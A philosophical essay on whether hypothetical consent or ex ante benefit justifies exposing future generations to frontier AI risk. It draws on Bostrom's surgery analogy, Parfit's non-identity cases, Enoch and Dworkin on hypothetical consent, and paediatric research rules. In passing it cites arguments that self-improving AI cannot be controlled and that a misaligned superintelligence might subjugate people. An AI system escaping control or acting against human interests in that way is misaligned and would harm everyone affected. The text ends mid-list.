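# Hypothetical Consent and Ex Ante Benefit as Justifications for Imposing AI Risk on Future People

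## The argument and the terms it depends on

Hypothetical consent and ex ante benefit are two ways of defending the imposition of a risk on someone who never agreed to it. The first holds that the person would have agreed if asked. The second holds that the risk was a good bet for the person when it was taken on their behalf, however it turned out. Doctors rely on both when they operate on an unconscious patient or on a child too young to understand. Both can also be used to defend the frontier AI gamble, meaning the development and deployment of the most capable AI systems when the result may be a very large benefit or an irreversible catastrophe. Many of the people with a stake in that gamble cannot be asked because they are not alive yet.

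### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares people alive today to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether to go ahead depends on, among other things, the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available later. The illness represents ageing and disease, and the operation represents superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, which might cure ageing and disease or might kill everyone.

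Bostrom offers this picture as a replacement for the comparison to Russian roulette. In 2024 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected to private companies playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain", as recorded in *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy (2023) argue that nobody can solve the problem of controlling an AI that improves itself, so even a relatively safe design would mean playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber".

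In Russell's image, a person who puts the revolver down is unharmed, but in Bostrom's, a heart patient who refuses surgery still dies of heart disease. Everyone now alive is in something like the patient's position. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out, and stopping AI would not save them. His correction is fair, because a life free of danger is the wrong baseline for judging the danger from AI. Russell also objects, however, that the companies stake other people's lives for their own profit, while Bostrom's patient weighs up the operation for himself. It takes a further argument to show that a surgeon may operate on a whole ward without asking, even if most of the patients would benefit.

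The dispute is practical. Russell repeated the charge at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies gamble in this way (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to stop, but that none can do so alone because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader. Analysts expected capital spending on AI in the United States to exceed $600 billion that year.

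### From people alive now to people not yet born

Bostrom's paper covers only people who already exist. He leaves for later work what he calls the impersonal perspective, which also includes generations whose existence depends on present choices. In his models, people now alive should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe, but this does not settle whether the gamble is acceptable for anyone born later, and he does not draw policy conclusions from the models. Applying the surgical comparison to future people therefore goes beyond his argument. Hunt and Yampolskiy, who criticize the gamble, do consider future people. They appeal to the philosopher Toby Ord's view that thinking about such risks must include humanity's whole likely future, which might run to billions of years.

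Bostrom calls his approach "person-affecting" because it is based on the interests of existing people, but philosophers more often use the phrase for a view about what makes acts wrong. On the narrow person-affecting view, an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person than an alternative would have been, and that person may not have been born yet. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* covers any person "who does or will exist". Someone who holds this view can therefore still object to a policy that will injure people in 2150. The impersonal view, in this literature, is that outcomes can be better or worse without being better or worse for anyone.

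The heart patient is already ill, but a person who will be born in 2150 has no illness to cure today. Much of the reason to hurry in Bostrom's models is that people would die during a delay, which cannot happen to people who have not yet been conceived. On the face of it, then, future people would prefer a later and safer operation, at least if the same people would be born either way. They also cannot make the decision themselves, as the heart patient can. Extending the comparison to them therefore requires replacing the adult who chooses for himself with something more like a child whose guardian chooses for her.

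With that change made, the argument runs as follows:

1. Future people cannot consent to the risks that present people impose on them.
2. It is permissible to impose a risk on someone without their consent if they would accept it, or if it is in their ex ante interest and someone entitled to decide for them accepts it.
3. The frontier AI gamble meets this condition for future people.
4. So present people may impose the frontier AI gamble on future people.

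The first premise is hard to dispute. Future people take no part in present politics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a permanent imbalance of power in which living people can set back future people's interests and future people can do almost nothing to them. But the premise does not favour either side, because future people cannot consent to a ban on advanced AI either, and a ban would also shape their lives. If lack of consent were enough to forbid a policy, it would forbid nearly every policy with lasting effects.

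Premise 2 is the main moral premise. It offers two separate grounds for permission, interest and hypothetical consent, which can support different conclusions. Bostrom remarks that few people would take a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, and that they might refuse even if heads also added a bonus year. For someone with forty years left, the flip with the bonus year is worth 40.5 years on average (half of 81), so it is slightly favorable if all life-years count equally. The refusal may show that later years matter less to people than earlier ones, in which case the bet was never in their interest; one of Bostrom's models makes a similar assumption. Or people may be entitled to turn down good bets with their own lives. On that second reading, a guardian relying on interest alone could accept a gamble for someone who would have refused it.

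Premise 3 depends partly on a forecast of how likely catastrophe is and how large the benefit would be. Hunt and Yampolskiy would reject most of the estimates that favour going ahead. The premise also assumes that future people have an interest that the gamble could serve, which is less obvious than it seems.

### Consent and its substitutes

Suppose a hospital is considering a dangerous heart operation. An adult patient who hears the odds and signs the form gives actual consent. If the patient is a small child, her parents may sign instead. This is proxy consent, which is agreement actually given by another person with the authority to decide. Both kinds of consent are events that happen on a particular day, and in both cases someone could have refused.

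Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would have given under specified conditions but did not give. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious man may say that the man would have agreed, but whether this is true depends on the conditions the surgeon has in mind. The same man might have refused in a panic in the ambulance and agreed after an hour with a cardiologist. If nobody specifies the conditions, the claim that he "would have consented" has no definite meaning.

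Retroactive endorsement is approval that a person gives after something has been done to them. Suppose the child who had the operation is now thirty and says she is glad that her parents consented to it. Unlike hypothetical consent, her approval is an attitude she actually holds. But she formed it when she could no longer refuse the operation, and children who died during the operation never had the chance to approve or object.

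Future people cannot give actual consent now. Parents can normally give proxy consent when a child needs surgery, but nobody has the same role for the people of 2150, although some theorists have proposed trustees or public offices to look after future generations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The argument therefore relies heavily on hypothetical consent and claims about interests.

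Whether a choice is in someone's interest can be judged before or after its outcome is known. Suppose a girl with a heart defect will live ten more years without surgery. With surgery, she has a 90% chance of living another sixty years and a 10% chance of dying immediately. Her expected remaining life is ten years without the operation and fifty-four with it (0.9 × 60). The operation is therefore in her ex ante interest, meaning that it is best for her judged by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Prospects are usually compared by expected welfare, which in this example is expected years of life. Ex post means judged by the actual outcome. If the operation succeeds, she is fifty years better off ex post. If she dies, she is ten years worse off, but her parents still made the best choice for her ex ante.

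An ex ante judgement is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses. If the girl's chance of surviving the operation were one in ten, her expected remaining life with surgery would be six years, and her parents should refuse. For the frontier AI gamble, there is no record of past cases from which to estimate the odds.

Decades before Bostrom's paper, Derek Parfit considered a defence of risks to future people in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, using an analogy with surgery. A surgeon saves an unconscious patient from blindness but leaves a scar on his face. The patient never agreed, but Parfit thinks the surgeon deserves no blame, because he could not ask and knew that the operation would not be worse for the patient. A community that exposes future people to harm cannot ask them either, and Parfit concludes only that it might have the same excuse. Unlike anyone who builds advanced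 AI, the surgeon knows in advance that the patient will keep his sight and have a scar. He can therefore defend himself ex post, while a defender of the AI gamble has only the ex ante defence, since some of the possible outcomes are disasters.

### Two cases about who gets born

Parfit had another reason to doubt that the surgeon's excuse applies to future people. The scarred patient would have existed without the operation, but many future people will owe their existence to the choice that puts them at risk. This creates the non-identity problem. It is hard to say that a choice harms or wrongs people who have lives worth living and would not have existed without it.

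The simplest example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child. Her friends urge her to wait, saying that having a child now will be worse for the child, because in a few years she could give him a better start. She goes ahead, and her son has a bad start that affects him throughout his life, though his life is well worth living. If she had waited, she would have conceived a different child from a different egg and sperm, and this boy would never have existed. Parfit still thinks she should have waited, but he denies that the reason can be that her decision was worse for her son.

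If someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, Parfit regards the injury as an ordinary harm. The child would have walked through the same wood unhurt if the glass had not been there. Distance in time therefore does not cause the trouble.

In his second story, the Risky Policy, a community has to choose between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least two centuries. The risky one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living during that time but creates dangers in the further future. The community chooses it, and long afterwards a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. In the best-known version, the danger comes from nuclear waste, which the community buries where no earthquake will strike for a few centuries. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases the radiation.

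The choice of policy also changes who is born, because it affects whom people marry and when they conceive their children. Parfit observes that the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early, must have affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. He thinks we can plausibly assume that after two centuries of such changes, nobody alive would have been born under both policies. The victims of the radiation had lives worth living and would never have lived under the safe policy, so the Risky Policy was not worse for them. Parfit contrasts them with the victims of a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste. His negligence leads to a similar disaster but has no effect on who is born, so it was plainly worse for those victims.

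People who accept this reasoning still disagree about what follows. Parfit was inclined to think the objection to the Risky Policy was as strong as the objection to the technician. Others think it is weaker or disappears. Those who think it disappears rely on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls the person-affecting intuition, which Parfit put as "what is bad must be bad for someone". Advanced AI would presumably change who is born at least as thoroughly as an energy policy, so most of the people whose interests premise 3 refers to are contingent people, who will exist under some of the available choices or outcomes but not others.

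### Extinction and lasting catastrophe

An "irreversible catastrophe" can mean either human extinction or a lasting catastrophe, and the difference is large for future people. Extinction kills those alive when it happens and prevents everyone who would have come after from existing, so unlike the Risky Policy, it leaves no later victims. A lasting catastrophe is also irreversible, but people still exist, with lives much worse than they could have been. Hunt and Yampolskiy describe something like this when they say that the best people could hope for from a vastly superior AI is benign neglect, and that stronger parties have generally crushed or subjugated weaker ones.

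Bostrom counts only human deaths in his probability of doom. He adds that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose aims conflict with human interests, might well leave some people alive. He therefore thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than his figures for extinction, perhaps as high as 100 per cent on his assumptions. The possibility of survivors may favour the gamble for someone who would otherwise die within a few decades, but it can count heavily against it for later generations, who would be born into whatever world the system left behind, and some of those worlds would be terrible.

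A person whom extinction prevents from ever existing does not suffer it, and it is unclear whether there is anyone whose consent or interest the argument could invoke. But if extinction came forty years after the launch of a superintelligence, it would also kill people born in the meantime, who are future people today and would be victims in the ordinary sense.

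## What hypothetical consent can justify

An unconscious woman arrives in an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to give one, but she cannot provide it. Most people think the doctor may go ahead, and the obvious explanation is that she would have agreed if awake. David Enoch (2017) uses this case in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* to ask how an agreement that never happened can affect what a doctor may do. Anyone who defends the frontier AI gamble by claiming that future people would accept it has to answer the same question.

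Enoch adds two more cases. In the first, a man is about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unstable, and a bystander who does not speak his language holds him back because an interpreter will take time to arrive. In the second, a state claims authority over citizens who never agreed to it, on the ground that they would have agreed if they had been rational. We are asked to imagine that the patient is awake, the man at the bridge is informed, and the citizens are rational. An appeal to consent works much better with some of these conditions than with others.

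### Two objections

Consent is a power that people exercise. If a woman tells her neighbour he may borrow her car, she permits something that would otherwise have been wrong. If she says nothing, she has not used the power, and it is hard to see why it should matter that she would have used it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which does not relieve thirst.

John Rawls argued for the principles of justice that people would agree on if they did not know their own talents and tastes. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose that on Monday Dworkin did not know what his painting was worth and would have sold it for $100, but on Tuesday he learned that it was valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted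 that price on Monday.

Dworkin thinks that ex ante interest, which he calls antecedent interest, has a similar limit. Before a race, it may be in a man's interest to sell his ticket on a longshot for twice what he paid, but that does not mean someone may take it from him at that price when the horse is about to win. A judgement made under great uncertainty may no longer justify an action once people know more. A developer who had a good ex ante case for the frontier AI gamble last year would need to justify the gamble again after learning that the odds were worse.

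Dworkin also gives the example of two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One proposes to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player might tell him that he would certainly have agreed to a rule of throwing in such hands if they had discussed it before the game. Dworkin thinks this only draws attention to how fair and sensible the rule is. If the other player could show that the rule was unfair, the appeal to his agreement would have no force.

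Enoch states this objection precisely in his Transitivity Argument. The "normative upshot" is the moral result that consent is supposed to explain, such as why the transfusion is permissible. The "underlying reasons" are whatever would lead the person to consent.

1. The normative upshot holds in virtue of hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent in virtue of the underlying reasons.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive, so if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
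4. Therefore, the normative upshot holds in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore, hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the normative upshot.

A defender of hypothetical consent believes the first premise. The second is hard to reject, because we imagine the patient awake so that she can respond to the considerations that matter, and it would be odd if she then agreed for no reason. She would presumably agree because she fears death, loves certain people, and has things she wants to finish, and the doctor could cite those reasons directly.

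Rejecting the third premise seems to Enoch to have drawbacks, but he sees a possible equivocation in the argument. If the patient's motives would cause her to agree but are not good reasons for a transfusion, "in virtue of" has a causal meaning in the second premise and a moral meaning in the first, so the argument may fail. The argument works best where the person would consent for good reasons, as the rational citizen would.

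Even if the argument is sound, hypothetical consent could still be useful as evidence. Enoch mentions people who ask what Jesus would do. They can treat the answer as a guide to the right action without believing that the action is right because Jesus would do it. A planner could likewise ask what future people would say to help her notice considerations she had overlooked. But someone who offers hypothetical consent as a justification is treating it as part of what makes the action right, not only as evidence that it is.

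Enoch combines the two objections using a distinction from Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher. In will-based theories, the role of consent is to show that a person's will is engaged in the right way, while in reason-based theories it is to show that the person has the right kind of reasons. If hypothetical consent is supposed to reflect someone's will, the problem is that she never exercised her will. If it is supposed to reflect her reasons, those reasons seem able to justify the act without the hypothetical consent.

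### Why a refusal can matter when nobody makes it

Enoch still thinks hypothetical consent matters, and he argues for this with a second patient, who is unconscious like the first but is a Christian Scientist deeply opposed to blood transfusions on religious grounds. He stipulates that survival would be equally good for both women. He is not sure that a transfusion would be wrong in the second case, but he is confident that there is some moral difference between the cases, which the women's equal interests cannot explain.

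He accepts the first four steps of the Transitivity Argument and disputes the fifth by comparing hypothetical consent to solubility. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and if any of them would produce the same biological effect, solubility may explain that effect better than any one structure does. Similarly, the first patient might have agreed because she feared death, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed whichever of these reasons she would have had, but may not proceed if she would have refused, then her hypothetical consent explains something that no single motive does. Actual consent works this way too, since a signature on a form usually counts whatever the signer's reasons were.

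This reply works for conditions such as "if she were awake" and "if he knew about the bridge". It is weaker for "if he were rational", as Enoch admits, because asking what a rational person would agree to may already be asking what there is good reason to agree to. The problem does not arise in the same way if "rational" means only choosing effective means to one's own ends, whatever they are.

To find out when hypothetical consent can replace actual consent, Enoch asks why actual consent matters and whether hypothetical consent serves the same purpose. He considers another unconscious patient, a man with an intense fear of needles. Like the Christian Scientist, this man would refuse the transfusion if he were awake. Enoch thinks the doctor may still treat him, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling.

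Enoch concludes that the two patients differ in the depth of their commitments. The man may regard his fear as something he is stuck with and would like to be rid of. The woman, a Christian Scientist, wants to have her religious commitment and wants it to guide what she does. Enoch uses this idea of desires about one's own desires, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made central to his account of freedom, to explain why overriding her would be an assault on her self. Several other explanations of the difference fail. Both patients would refuse if awake, and we can suppose that both would agree if they were rational. Retroactive endorsement does not separate them either, since the woman might turn out to be happy about the transfusion.

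He calls the value at stake non-alienation, meaning that a person can live by her own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can protect it if the imagined conditions bring out those commitments and filter out desires she does not identify with.

Sovereignty, which means having the final say, is different. Enoch describes his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but if he insists, the decision is his, even if he would have decided otherwise under better conditions. For the same reason, hypothetical consent cannot make sex permissible when someone has refused it. Enoch also thinks that a dictatorship that ruled in perfect harmony with everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship.

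One might object that the commitments now provide the whole justification, which would make hypothetical consent redundant again. Enoch replies in part that the content of the commitment does not matter. A Jehovah's Witness would have the same claim as the Christian Scientist, and a doctor can respect the refusal either patient would have made without thinking that the patient's religion gives anyone a good reason to refuse blood.

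Enoch also imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is as devout as the first but weak-willed, and who would have begged for the transfusion if awake. The doctor should withhold treatment if she goes by his commitments, but treat him if she goes by his hypothetical consent. Enoch is unsure what she should do, but thinks the case differs both from that of the steadfast believer and from that of a patient with no religious objection. If so, both the commitments and the hypothetical consent matter. An uncertain intuition about one case is weak evidence for this. Still, it makes little difference to future people which of the two is more basic, because both require a person who already has a will or some commitments.

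### People who have no commitments yet

Dworkin accepted that hypothetical consent can help to justify a transfusion. If the doctor has every reason to think that an unconscious man would agree to it, that fact matters even if the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. Dworkin explained this exception by saying that the patient's "will was inclined towards the decision at the time". His explanation does not cover people who will be born in 2150, because they have no will today.

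In a similar dispute, some critics oppose heritable genetic changes because later generations have not consented to them. Gunderson (2008) argues in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that this objection is confused, because saying that a person who does not yet exist fails to consent makes no more sense than saying that she consents. Her approval after she is born comes too late to count as consent, just as an owner's later approval of a theft does not turn it into a loan.

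Gunderson argues that the absence of future people's consent gives no reason to prohibit anything. The right not to receive medical treatment without consent is partly defined by consent, so it belongs only to people who can in some sense give or withhold it. He adds that the objection that future people have not consented would apply equally to changes that benefited them. It would be absurd to refuse to prevent a child from being born with Tay-Sachs, a devastating genetic disease, on the ground that she had not agreed.

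This argument is less convincing for harms that people suffer as adults. Suppose someone hides a bomb today that will kill a woman in 2150. By then she will have an ordinary right not to be killed, and she will never have waived it. It would be strange to excuse the bomber because she could not have waived it when he hid the bomb. An AI catastrophe could kill people who hold the same right, so their lack of consent may matter even if failing to ask them now does not wrong them.

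Gunderson accepts hypothetical consent for patients who were once competent and whose values are known, and for most strangers in an emergency room, since nearly everyone wants life-saving treatment. He rejects it for future people. He says we cannot speak coherently of what they would consent to now, and that asking what they would consent to later only returns us to approval after the fact.

Gunderson seems to go too far here. We can imagine a woman of 2150 with the values she will actually have, but without knowledge of how things turned out, and ask whether she would have accepted the odds as they looked in 2026. That question makes sense, and it differs from asking whether she is glad afterwards, but it is hard to answer. Gunderson is more persuasive when he points out that nobody can predict which technologies will shape people's values several generations from now, or how their moral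 and political debates will turn out.

Advanced AI would itself be one of those technologies. Someone who grew up in a society that depended on superintelligence might find it obvious that the risk was worth taking, while someone who grew up under a long and successful ban might find it just as obvious that it wasn't. If a defender of the gamble may appeal to the values it would produce, then defenders of almost any policy could claim hypothetical consent, as long as the policy shaped future people's values thoroughly enough. The Christian Scientist, by contrast, held her commitments before the doctor met her, which is part of why following them respects her.

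### What remains besides interests

In the debate over whether it is wrong to have children, philosophers have tested hypothetical consent on people who do not yet exist. Anti-natalists think it is almost always wrong. One argument for their view, which draws on Seana Shiffrin's work, is that parents impose the serious harms of life on someone who has not agreed to them. Parents might reply that the child would agree if asked. Singh (2018) distinguishes two versions of this reply in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*. The subjective version appeals to what a particular person would rationally accept given her own aims, and the objective version to what anyone ought to accept because it promotes things that are good for everyone.

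Singh rejects the subjective version because people who do not exist have no preferences. Parents may know a good deal about their future child from their own genes and circumstances, but they cannot reliably predict what the child will want, since even siblings often want very different things. The present generation knows far less about strangers who will live a century from now.

The objective version avoids this problem by assuming that a person would accept whatever everyone ought to accept, so her only reasons are the ones the theorist supplies. Enoch's reply to the Transitivity Argument depended on the many personal reasons a patient might have had, any one of which would be enough. Without those personal reasons, that argument looks sound, and saying that people would consent to something adds very little to saying that it would be good for them.

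Gunderson draws much the same conclusion about proxy consent. If a relative knows what a formerly competent patient wanted, she can decide as the patient would have. If the patient was never competent, the relative can only do what seems best for the patient, and a best-interests standard replaces consent.

In *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Magnusson (2026) finds several replies to the anti-natalists less persuasive than they first appear. One of these replies is that parents can normally infer a child's hypothetical consent. A person can doubt this claim without accepting anti-natalism. Singh, for example, doubts it but does not say that procreation is always wrong.

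A defender of hypothetical consent might claim only that we can presume future people's consent. Fritz Allhoff argues that we can do so for improvements in primary goods, such as intelligence, which it is reasonable to value whatever else one values. Gunderson replies that we can always imagine someone who would reject such a good. Following Jürgen Habermas, he notes that even an excellent memory can be a curse for people who have things they need to forget. On its own this reply is weak, because a presumption can be reasonable despite exceptions. Doctors, for example, presume that strangers want transfusions, although some strangers are Christian Scientists.

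Even if people agree about what is good, we cannot infer that they would consent to the same gambles. We can safely presume that most people in 2150 will want to be alive, healthy and free, but this doesn't tell us what chance of losing those things they would accept for a chance of having more of them. In Bostrom's coin-flip example, two people might value every year of life equally and still disagree about whether to take the bet. A defender of the frontier AI gamble therefore needs to know future people's attitudes to risk. An emergency doctor rarely needs to know her patient's attitude to risk, because the patient will die without the transfusion.

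Some future people would presumably refuse the risk out of deep conviction. Suppose a doctor must either treat ten unconscious patients together or leave them all untreated. She knows that eight would accept the treatment and two would refuse it on principle, but not which two. On Enoch's account, those two have an objection even if treatment is in their interest. If the same is true of convictions that people will form later, hypothetical consent adds a complaint against the gamble that a claim about interests leaves out. But the doctor cannot simply give in to that complaint, since leaving everyone untreated would override the eight. A permanent ban on advanced AI would similarly go against the convictions of anyone who would have wanted it built.

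In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, the philosopher Cynthia Stark (2000) suggests another way to defend hypothetical consent. She calls Dworkin's objection "the standard indictment" and argues that it misses theories that use hypothetical consent to justify moral principles. Few people think that the duty not to harm others needlessly binds only those who have agreed to it, so a theory that derives this duty from what idealized people would choose is not using hypothetical consent as a substitute for actual consent. Stark counts T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is permissible if it follows principles that no one could reasonably reject, as a theory of this kind.

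Someone could use this approach to defend a principle that allows one generation to take large risks on behalf of later ones. The painting example would not refute this defense, because the defender would no longer be predicting what any actual person would say. But the outcome would depend heavily on how the theorist described the choosers. Dworkin reports that Rawls thought caution was the only rational policy for self-interested people choosing in ignorance, while his critics thought natural gamblers would choose differently. Cautious choosers would probably turn down the frontier AI gamble. A defender who preferred gamblers would have to explain why their attitude to risk was the right one for this purpose, and the justification would rest on that explanation.

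Sovereignty raises a separate difficulty. Enoch thinks it is mostly irrelevant when a patient is unconscious. Future people also cannot decide now, but many could decide later if the present generation left the question open. The man at the bridge can decide for himself once the interpreter arrives, so the reason for holding him back is also a reason to postpone an irreversible step. Postponement would not give everyone a say, since whoever finally took the step would be deciding for people born afterwards. People whom the technology might have saved would also die in the meantime. But if building superintelligence is more like governing people than treating them, then on Enoch's view hypothetical consent could not make up for their having had no say.

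Gunderson would replace consent with respect for moral agency, the ability to reflect on moral questions and act on the answers. He thinks we should act so that later people can do this, whatever they come to value. He would welcome a genetic change that helped people suppress violent urges when reason required it, but would object to one that deadened their empathy. By his standard, it would be a lasting catastrophe if AI took away people's capacity for moral judgement, even if they lived comfortably. An estimate of expected welfare based only on comfort and years of life would omit that loss, though one based on a broader idea of welfare could include it.

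## When a guardian may accept a serious risk for a child

Parents who agree to a dangerous operation for a child too young to have an opinion say that it is best for the child and that the decision is theirs to make. They rarely defend it by guessing what the child would say. Their defense matches the other ground for permission in premise 2 of the argument, which requires that the risk be in the person's ex ante interest and that someone entitled to decide accept it. If this ground also covers people born in 2150, a defender of the frontier AI gamble does not need hypothetical consent.

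### Substituted judgment and best interests

Suppose a man of sixty has a severe stroke and cannot decide whether doctors should operate, so his daughter must decide for him. If she knows his views well enough, she should use substituted judgment, which means making the decision he would have made. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) observe in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* that most clinical ethicists have asked themselves at some point, "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?" The standard is based on respect for autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. The daughter can reconstruct her father's decision from what he said and how he lived. If he always insisted that he would rather die than live paralysed, she should give that great weight, even if she suspects that he would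 adapt.

Parents deciding for a newborn must use the best-interests standard and choose what would generally be good for someone in her position. They cannot use substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would, because she has never held a view about anything. A mother who would refuse a blood transfusion for herself on religious grounds cannot use substituted judgment to refuse one for her baby, because the baby has no religion. The same limit applies to anyone deciding for people who do not exist yet, since they have not formed any views either.

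The best-interests standard is vaguer than it sounds. *The theorisation of ‘best interests’ in bioethical accounts of decision-making* (Birchley, 2021) draws on 57 sources and describes the theory behind the standard as unclear and rarely articulated. *Best Interest, Harm, God’s Will, Parental Discretion, or Utility* (Lantos, 2018) introduces a set of essays whose writers agree that children have moral claims but disagree about how to weigh their interests. Lantos, a paediatrician, takes this disagreement as a sign that nobody has found a principle that resolves every case. The vagueness is awkward when the choice involves risk. An adult can decide for himself whether a small chance of death is worth a large chance of better health, but a baby has no attitude to risk, so her parents have to choose one for her.

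### What the American rules allow

Rules for medical research are more precise, because researchers have aims besides the child's recovery and regulators have had to decide how much risk a child may bear for those aims. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the rules for research that it conducts or funds. Its *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017) requires a committee called an institutional review board to consider how risky a study is and whether it offers the child a prospect of direct benefit.

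If the risk is no more than minimal, the board must mainly check that the researchers will ask for the parents' permission and for the agreement of any child old enough to give it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices, has similar rules. The FDA's draft guidance, *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children* (2022), describes minimal risk as the kind that healthy children in safe surroundings meet in daily life or at a routine check-up. A single blood test may qualify.

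If a riskier study might help the children in it, the expected benefit to them must also justify the risk, and the balance of benefit and risk must be at least as good for them as under any available alternative. HHS sets no upper limit on the risk in such studies, so a board could approve a treatment that might well kill a dying child if nothing else offered her a better chance.

If a study offers a child no prospect of direct benefit, its risk may be only a minor increase over minimal risk, it must be likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition, and both parents must normally agree. The FDA adds that any harm should be temporary and reversible, with at most an extremely small chance of severe harm. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can still approve a study that exceeds these limits, after consulting experts and inviting public comment, but only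 if it addresses a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. Parents may therefore accept a large risk to their child when the child may benefit, but ordinarily almost no risk when only other children would.

The FDA also advises boards to judge each procedure in a study separately. Suppose researchers in a drug trial want to give a child a placebo through a catheter in a large central vein, and she does not otherwise need the catheter. Because she will not receive the drug, its possible benefit cannot justify the risk of the catheter.

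### How much risk parents accept

Sickle cell disease is an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain and sometimes strokes. In 1991, a bone marrow transplant was the only treatment that had reportedly cured it, but transplants for other diseases carried a 10 to 50% risk of death. *Bone Marrow Transplantation for Sickle Cell Disease* (Kodish, Lantos and colleagues, 1991) reports interviews with 67 parents of children at a university hospital clinic about whether they would accept such a risk.

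They based their questions on the standard gamble, a method for measuring how bad someone considers a condition to be. The interviewers first described an imaginary transplant that was certain to cure the child and carried no risk of death. They then raised the chance of death in steps of five percentage points and recorded the highest risk each parent would accept. If a parent cares only about the child's expected welfare, her limit shows how she values life with the disease. On a scale where death is 0 and a cured life is 1, a limit of 15% means that she values life with sickle cell disease at 0.85, the expected value of the transplant at that risk (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0).

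Of the 67 parents, 36 (54%) would accept some risk of death and 31 would accept none. Twenty-five (37%) would accept a risk of at least 15%, the researchers' estimate of the actual risk, and eight (12%) would accept 50% or more. The parents' answers were unrelated to how ill the child was.

Some of the 31 may have thought that life with the disease was hardly worse than life without it. Others may have been unwilling to risk causing their child's death by their own choice, however good the odds. A calculation of expected welfare leaves out that reluctance. Parents who had heard the same description of the treatment differed in the highest risk they would accept, from zero to 50 percent or more. Anyone who says that a reasonable guardian would accept a particular risk for future people has to explain which of these parents were unreasonable.

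The interviewers also described graft-versus-host disease, in which the donated cells attack the patient's body. Of the 25 parents who would accept a 15% or greater chance of their child's death, only nine would also accept a 15% chance of this disease. The frontier AI gamble could also end in a lasting catastrophe short of extinction, and a guardian who would tolerate some risk of extinction might not accept this additional risk.

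These parents were answering questions about hypothetical transplants. Walters, Patience and colleagues (1996) reported on 22 real ones in a paper also called *Bone marrow transplantation for sickle cell disease*. The patients were under 16, had a matching brother or sister as a donor, and had already developed complications, including strokes in twelve of them. Two of the 22 died, or about 9%, but the group is too small to show that the earlier estimate of 15% was too high.

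### An operation before birth

Guardians can accept risks even for a patient who has not been born. In the most common form of spina bifida, the spinal cord protrudes through the back in a fluid-filled sac. About a tenth of babies born with the condition die, and long-term survivors have major disabilities, including paralysis. Surgeons normally repair the back soon after birth, but the damage seems to get worse in the womb, so in 1997 some surgeons began to operate on fetuses. By 2003 they had treated more than 200. The results looked better than those of earlier patients, but such comparisons are unreliable, and there were signs that the operation led to more deaths and premature births.

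Three American hospitals therefore started a randomised trial, and every other fetal surgery centre in the country agreed not to perform the operation during the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 183 pregnant women either to fetal surgery before the 26th week of pregnancy or to standard surgery on the baby after birth. In December 2010, an independent committee recommended stopping the trial before it reached the planned 200 women because fetal surgery was working better.

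The researchers had one-year results for the children of 158 women. The first main measure was the share of children who had died before or soon after birth, had received a shunt (a tube that drains fluid from the brain) or had met the criteria for one. It was 68% in the fetal surgery group and 98% in the other group. Among the children examined at 30 months, 42% of the fetal surgery group could walk without braces or other aids, compared with 21% of the other group.

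The operation also did harm. Babies in the fetal surgery group were born about three weeks earlier on average, and 13% were born before the 30th week, compared with none in the other group. Two babies in each group died around the time of birth. No mothers died, but about a third of those who had fetal surgery had a very thin or partly open scar in the womb at delivery, and they would need a caesarean in any later pregnancy.

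Unlike the parents in the sickle cell interviews, these women agreed to a real operation, and they bore part of the risk themselves. They could have waited for surgery after birth, which carried less risk of prematurity and would have been the better choice if it had worked as well, but the trial showed that it generally didn't.

### The conditions for a serious risk

The research rules and the two medical cases suggest four conditions under which a guardian may accept a serious risk for someone else:

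1. There is already a patient who needs help.
2. The patient faces a serious harm without treatment.
3. No available alternative, including waiting, offers a better balance of benefit and risk.
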